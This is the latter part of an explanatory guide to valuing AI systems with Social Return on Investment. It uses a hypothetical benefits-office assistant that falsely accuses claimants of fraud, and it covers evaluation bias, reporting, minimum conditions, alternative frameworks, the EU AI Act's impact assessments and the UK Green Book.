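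Social Value International also runs an assurance scheme, in which reviewers check a finished report. *Methodological Quality Analysis*, another page from the same project, found that assured reports met 57.7% of the principles on average, compared with 37.9% for other reports. Only eight of the 376 reports with readable text were assured, so the gap could easily reflect which organisations seek assurance rather than what the reviewers changed. The scores also measure the principles loosely: a report earned credit for "verify the result" if it contained a sensitivity analysis, whether or not anyone independent had checked it. The two averages are also inconsistent with the project's overall average of 41.2%, since 57.7% for eight reports and 37.9% for the other 368 imply about 38%.

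Assurance is still worth having, since a reviewer may notice a missing group of stakeholders or an unexplained zero. But a reviewer who checks only that each step is present would miss a price that is 50 times the figure in its source. The commissioner should therefore ask the reviewer to rebuild the ratio from the value map and trace the largest prices to their sources.

### Who pays, and which results get published

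The people who commission or carry out SROI studies often have a stake in the result. The lead author of the tuberculosis study worked for the organisation that ran the programme. Researchers from the group that evaluated the health bus had helped to design it, according to the group's announcement, *Sunderland Health Bus pilot improves access to care* (NIHR ARC North East and North Cumbria, 2026). In it, the group advertised a 10% return and a projected 100% return if the service expanded, but did not mention the assumptions under which the bus would lose money. The researchers published those assumptions five months later, after the organisation behind the bus had secured funding for a permanent one.

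A stake in the result affects which mistakes people look for, although it does not show which figure is wrong, and an independent analyst can make the same mistakes. An analyst who gets a ratio of 0.4 for a popular service will probably check every price, while one who gets 1.10 may accept the result. The same temptation affects how people describe the result. In *Evaluation of the Horden Together Partnership*, Boath, Janac and colleagues (2026) report £21.26 for every £1 invested in a public-service partnership in County Durham. They conclude that the findings demonstrate "clear value for money" because any figure above £1 is a positive return, a test that the health bus would also pass.

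Publication bias distorts the record further, because organisations have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. Suppose 20 benefits offices each study an assistant that exactly breaks even, and errors put ten of the ratios at 0.7 and ten at 1.3. If only the offices with the higher ratios publish, all ten published studies will be favourable. The lowest ratio in the 383 reports was 0.83, but at least one organisation in the sector has probably run a programme that did worse.

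Research on AI shows a similar pattern. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 economic evaluations, mostly of AI that helps to screen for or diagnose disease. Twenty-one found that the AI saved money, and another 17 found that it was worth its cost. These are mainly cost-effectiveness studies rather than SROI studies, but their inputs have similar weaknesses. Only six of the 32 studies of screening and diagnosis took the AI's cost from observed use. Others relied on assumptions, experts or manufacturers. Four of the 40 counted the AI's cost as zero, one of them because patients would pay for it themselves.

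Gao and colleagues scored the studies' methods at 85.7 out of 100 on average, although 21 of the 40 did not report testing their models against other evidence. They say publication bias may have inflated the results. The count of 38 out of 40 is weak evidence of how often an ordinary purchase will succeed. Some of the AI is probably still good value, since software that reads a scan accurately can save a specialist's time.

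One of the two unfavourable studies compared PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, with a plush toy that had no AI. The robot cost much more and improved patients' health only slightly more. It might have looked much better if the study had compared it with no toy. The other study found that AI screening for diabetic eye disease in urban China was not worth its cost compared with human graders, largely because the graders' wages were low.

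A commissioner can reduce these biases before the work starts. The contract can require publication whatever the result, and the analyst can fix the comparison and the main prices in advance.

### Questions to ask

Each of these questions would have revealed a fault in one of the studies above. A reader with little time should start with the rows that contribute most to the ratio.

| Question | Fault it would have caught |
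|---|---|
| 1. Does each row count people whose lives changed, or just people who used the service? | NESTORE's largest benefit depends only on the number of users |
| 2. What is the ratio without its largest row? | NESTORE's ratio in Lombardy falls from 2.28 to 0.27 |
| 3. Does each large price match its source? | The health bus study's COPD price is 50 times the cited figure |
| 4. What evidence supports each deduction, especially a zero? | NESTORE has no deadweight or drop-off for ten years |
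| 5. Does the same change appear in more than one row? | The health bus study uses 18 referrals three times |
| 6. Is every benefit a change in someone's life? | The tuberculosis study counts new funding as a benefit |
| 7. Are the quantities believable when compared between places? | NESTORE prevents 13 times as many strokes per user in Catalonia as in Lombardy |
| 8. Which harms have no row? | The NESTORE study leaves out the sale of users' data |
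| 9. Did anyone measure the cost, and does it include everything? | Some evaluations of AI for older people treat the AI as free |
| 10. Does the sensitivity analysis change the assumptions that matter most? | The tuberculosis study varies only the discount rate |
| 11. Would something cheaper do the same job? | The robotic seal was barely better than a plush toy |
| 12. Who paid for the study, and did anyone without a stake recalculate it? | Only NESTORE's own consortium validated its model |

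## Reporting the result and deciding what it can be used for

How good a study has to be depends on the decision it will be used for. The benefits office can use rough figures to choose which of the assistant's answers to rewrite first, but those figures can't justify making every office in the country buy the assistant.

### How much evidence each use needs

| Use | What the study has to get right | When a rough study is enough |
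|---|---|---|
| Improving one's own service | Which groups gain or lose most | Usually, if the office can easily reverse the change |
| Choosing between designs | The difference between the designs | If the same design wins at every plausible price |
| Procurement | Each supplier's results on the same cases | For shortening a list of suppliers |
| Public claims | The size of each effect, and what the study leaves out | Only if the claim is as cautious as the evidence |
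| Regulation | Effects across many deployments, including on people who had no say | For deciding what to study next |

Social Value UK defends rough figures, as it defended self-reports, mainly by considering what organisations would do without them. It worried that stricter guidance would make SROI seem expensive and complex and so put organisations off. It also noted that many organisations repeat their SROI studies because they find them "good enough" for their purpose.

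Fujiwara's criticisms were about public policy, mostly in central government, where mistakes affect far more people. Social Value UK accepted that such work needs more rigour, but said that governments sometimes make policy without rigorous evidence, so a rough study might still be useful there. This is the weaker part of its case, because a rough figure improves on a guess only if its errors don't mostly point the same way, and self-reports and missing deductions tend to push SROI ratios up.

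A constant bias matters less when an organisation compares its own results from year to year. If claimants overstate the assistant's benefit by about a third every year, the figure is always too high but still shows whether the service is improving. A government choosing between an assistant and more caseworkers can't assume the bias cancels out, because it may affect only one of the options.

In procurement, the office should set the prices itself and ask suppliers only for quantities. Experienced staff could recheck a set of past claims, and the office could then run each supplier's system on those claims and count the wrongful flags.

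### Why ratios from different studies should not be ranked

Charity Intelligence, a Canadian organisation that analyses charities for donors, describes in *Dare to Compare* the common frustration that charities advertise their ratios while the practitioners' network tells donors not to draw conclusions from one charity's 45:1 and another's 4:1. The network's advice is right, though the complaint is fair, because putting a ratio in a fundraising leaflet encourages donors to make that comparison. According to Pro Bono Australia's *UK Report Highlights Limitations of SROI* (2011), the Third Sector Research Centre, a British research group, also warned funders against using SROI to choose between organisations, but thought that comparing one organisation's ratios over time might be useful.

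*Articulating the “How” of Social Return on Investment* (Warren, 2024) uses an SROI study of a non-profit organisation to show how many "moments of judgment" go into a ratio. Two offices with the same assistant and the same results could report ratios of 1.39 and 2.77 because only the second assumed that the time savings last three years. Ranking the offices by these ratios would place the second higher only because of that assumption.

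A funder who needs to rank projects should have one analyst recalculate every ratio from the original quantities, using the same prices, period and treatment of harms. The analyst should then change each shared price for all the projects at once. If the ranking stays the same, it doesn't matter that the ranges for their ratios overlap.

Even ratios calculated by a common method can get too much attention. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) acknowledged complaints that officials overemphasise benefit-cost ratios. The 2026 Green Book states that the government does not choose projects solely by the highest ratio. HM Treasury defines value for money as a balanced judgement that also covers unpriced effects, risk, public spending and who gains or loses.

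### What to put in the report

Social Value UK has itself warned about publishing a ratio without the information behind it. For the larger benefits office, the report could begin with two sentences that don't mention the ratio:

*The assistant saves claimants about 135,000 hours a year and leads the office to falsely accuse 400 people of fraud. In its present form, it is worth using only if a false accusation does less than £3,475 of harm.*

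A table organized by stakeholder would come next, showing each effect in its own units beside its price. The quantities below are net of deadweight and attribution.

| Stakeholder | Change in one year | Value | Range | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants who save time | 135,000 hours | £1.08m | £0.81m to £1.35m | £6 to £10 an hour |
| Claimants who feel less anxious | 120 WELLBYs | £1.56m | £0.94m to £2.18m | 0.03 to 0.07 points per person |
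| Call-centre staff | 4 people lose their jobs | −£0.24m | −£0.18m to −£0.37m | Strong or weak job market |
| People exposed to power-plant pollution | 100 MWh of electricity | −£0.01m | About −£0.01m | The data centre's location |
| People wrongly flagged | 400 false accusations | −£1.00m | −£0.60m to −£10.20m | £1,500 to £25,500 each |

The range in the last row is almost five times as wide as the other four combined, so better evidence on the value of an hour would not settle whether to use the assistant.

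The report should also compare the designs the office could choose. The table below uses the earlier example of a human check that costs £300,000 a year and prevents 300 of the 400 false accusations.

| | Assistant as it runs now | Assistant with the check |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations | 400 | 100 |
| Investment | £1.0m | £1.3m |
| Ratio at £1,500 per accusation | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| Ratio at £2,500 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
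| Ratio at £25,500 | −7.81 | −0.12 |
| Break-even price | £3,475 | £10,900 |

At £1,500 per accusation, the design with the higher ratio is the wrong choice. The check costs £300,000 and prevents £450,000 of harm, so it raises the net benefit from £790,000 to £940,000. It lowers the ratio only because it increases the investment by 30%. Managers should therefore choose between designs by net benefit, unless the £300,000 would do more good elsewhere.

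Finally, the report should list what the analyst did not price, with a quantity where one exists:

- **Abandoned claims:** Some people did not claim because the assistant wrongly told them they were not eligible. The office has not yet followed up enough conversations to know how many.
- **Privacy:** The supplier stores claimants' conversations.
- **Unequal errors:** The report gives the rate of wrongful flags for each group of claimants.
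- **Remaining staff:** Call-centre staff now handle a larger share of difficult calls.
- **Data labellers:** The supplier has not disclosed who did the work or what it paid them.

Pricing most of these would lower the ratio, so readers should treat 1.39 as closer to an upper limit than to a midpoint.

### Minimum conditions

Even a full report lets managers trade one person's harm for another's gain, and the argument from rights is that some harms should not be traded. Giving those harms more weight doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough gain to others can still outweigh them. Thoma (2021), in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, argues that a single measure of wellbeing limits how far an analyst can take distribution into account, even with extra weight for worse-off people. If the analyst instead sets a minimum condition, a system that breaches it fails whatever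 its benefits.

*Optimising for Flourishing* builds such conditions into its approval rule. An organisation should normally approve or expand an AI system only if:

1. the system's total effect on human flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened without it
2. no important dimension of flourishing, such as health or relationships, falls below a limit agreed in advance
3. no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss
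4. the result holds under other weights, measures, periods and assumptions about causes
5. the system does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

The paper recommends setting the limits through stakeholder participation, ethical and legal requirements, and discussion of the particular case, so that the organisation deploying the system does not decide alone. The benefits office could start with what the law already requires, then look at what its human caseworkers achieve. It should invite people whom the office has falsely accused to help set the rest, and publish the conditions before anyone sees the results. They might be:

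- A member of staff reviews the evidence before the office stops any payment.
- The office repays anyone it wrongly stopped paying within ten working days.
- In every group of claimants, the assistant wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of people.

The current design fails the review condition even at £1,500 per accusation, where its ratio is 1.79. The design with the human check passes that condition but still has to meet the other two.

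A condition needs a standard of proof as well as a limit. If the office rechecks 300 randomly chosen claimants from one group and finds no wrongful flags, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence). The office would need to recheck about 600 claimants and find no wrongful flags to show that the rate is below 0.5%. Without a standard of proof, the smallest groups would pass most easily because the office has the least data on them.

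Under a fixed limit, a system with an error rate of 0.49% can pass while one with 0.51% fails, although claimants would hardly notice the difference. Too many conditions could also block every new system while an equally harmful old one stays in place. The office should keep the list of conditions short and test its current service against it too.

### Three alternatives to SROI

*Optimising for Flourishing* proposes a measure called Return on Flourishing, which divides the change in flourishing by the resources invested. Flourishing has six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The measure can therefore include harms without pricing them, but combining the dimensions requires weights, which, like prices, set a rate of exchange between them. The approval rule, not the measure, stops gains from cancelling serious harms.

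In the paper's hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the company makes money, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the approval rule the company would have to redesign the work, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains, and then measure the effects again.

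Rare harms could still disappear in an average. If each of the 400 falsely accused people lost two points of emotional wellbeing, the average across 200,000 claimants would fall by only 0.004 points. The safeguard works only if the analyst treats the accused as a separate group. Nobody has tested Return on Flourishing in a field trial, and *Optimising for Flourishing* acknowledges that its weights have no empirical basis so far.

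*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) describes the Holistic Return on Ethics framework, designed at the University of Notre Dame and IBM to help companies justify spending on AI ethics. The framework counts the company's financial returns, its reputation and the new capabilities it gains. Unlike SROI, it counts harm to others only if that harm eventually affects the company. If ten of the 400 falsely accused people won £5,000 each in compensation, the office would record a loss of £50,000 under this framework, compared with £1 million of harm in the SROI study.

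In an example invented by Bevilacqua and colleagues, a company spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks and avoids a $6 million fine the following year. After discounting, the return is 440%. Including good publicity and a further investment that makes software testing cheaper brings it to 385%. But the example treats the fine as certain. If the chance of a fine were 10%, the expected return from avoiding it would be −46%, and the company would have no financial reason to buy the platform, although the people at risk would need protection just as much. The researchers say they have no data yet to support the framework. The framework may help persuade a finance director, but it can't replace a study of everyone affected.

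Multi-criteria analysis lets managers include a harm without naming a price. They score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. If cost is one of the criteria, however, the weights imply a price. Suppose managers give 20 points to cutting the cost from £1.3 million to nothing, and 50 points to cutting false accusations from 400 to none:

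value of one point = £1,300,000 ÷ 20 = £65,000

implied price of one accusation = (50 ÷ 400) × £65,000 = £8,125

If the managers also accept the SROI study's other prices, a price of £8,125 per false accusation rules out the present design and supports the one with the human check. Calculating the implied price also shows when weights were set carelessly. If the options ranged only from 390 to 400 false accusations and managers still gave that criterion 50 points, the implied price would be £325,000 per accusation.

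The method also lets a large gain on one criterion make up for a very bad score on another, unless the managers add a veto. The method is most useful when managers can say which harms matter more but can't defend a price for them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A benefits office in an EU country would probably need one for software that flags possibly fraudulent claims, because the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

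The duty does not apply yet. An amending law published in July 2026 moved the start date for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Article 27 of the Act lists what the assessment must cover:

- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
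- what specific harms those groups risk
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

None of these requires a money value, and a high SROI ratio would not satisfy any of them. The stakeholder table and the list of unpriced effects would help with the sections on affected groups and harms. Decision Focus, a company that sells compliance software, says the European Commission has planned a template for the assessments.

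EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. But it worries about a provision that lets organisations refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the material. An office that relied too heavily on this provision could describe how it protects claimants' data and say little about false accusations.

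British government departments must follow HM Treasury's Green Book for proposals that involve significant public spending. The Green Book tells analysts to price an effect where possible, to give a number if they can't price it, and to describe it in words if they can't reliably count it either. For example, the number of species a project harms can be counted but not priced, and effects on national security generally can't be priced. The summary table for decision-makers must show these unpriced effects alongside the priced ones, together with the risks, the cost to the public sector and the effects on different groups.

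The Green Book also allows minimum conditions. Before comparing costs and benefits in detail, analysts must drop every option that does not meet the proposal's objectives, except the existing arrangements, which they keep as a benchmark. If the office makes human review of every stopped payment an objective, a design without that review can't be chosen because it is cheaper.

When a proposal's benefits have no price, HM Treasury allows analysts to compare the cost per unit of benefit instead. The human check costs £1,000 for each false accusation it prevents. If retraining the model would prevent 150 false accusations for £90,000, the cost would be £600 each. The office could then start with the retraining without deciding what preventing a false accusation is worth, though it would still have to decide how many more false accusations it should pay to prevent.
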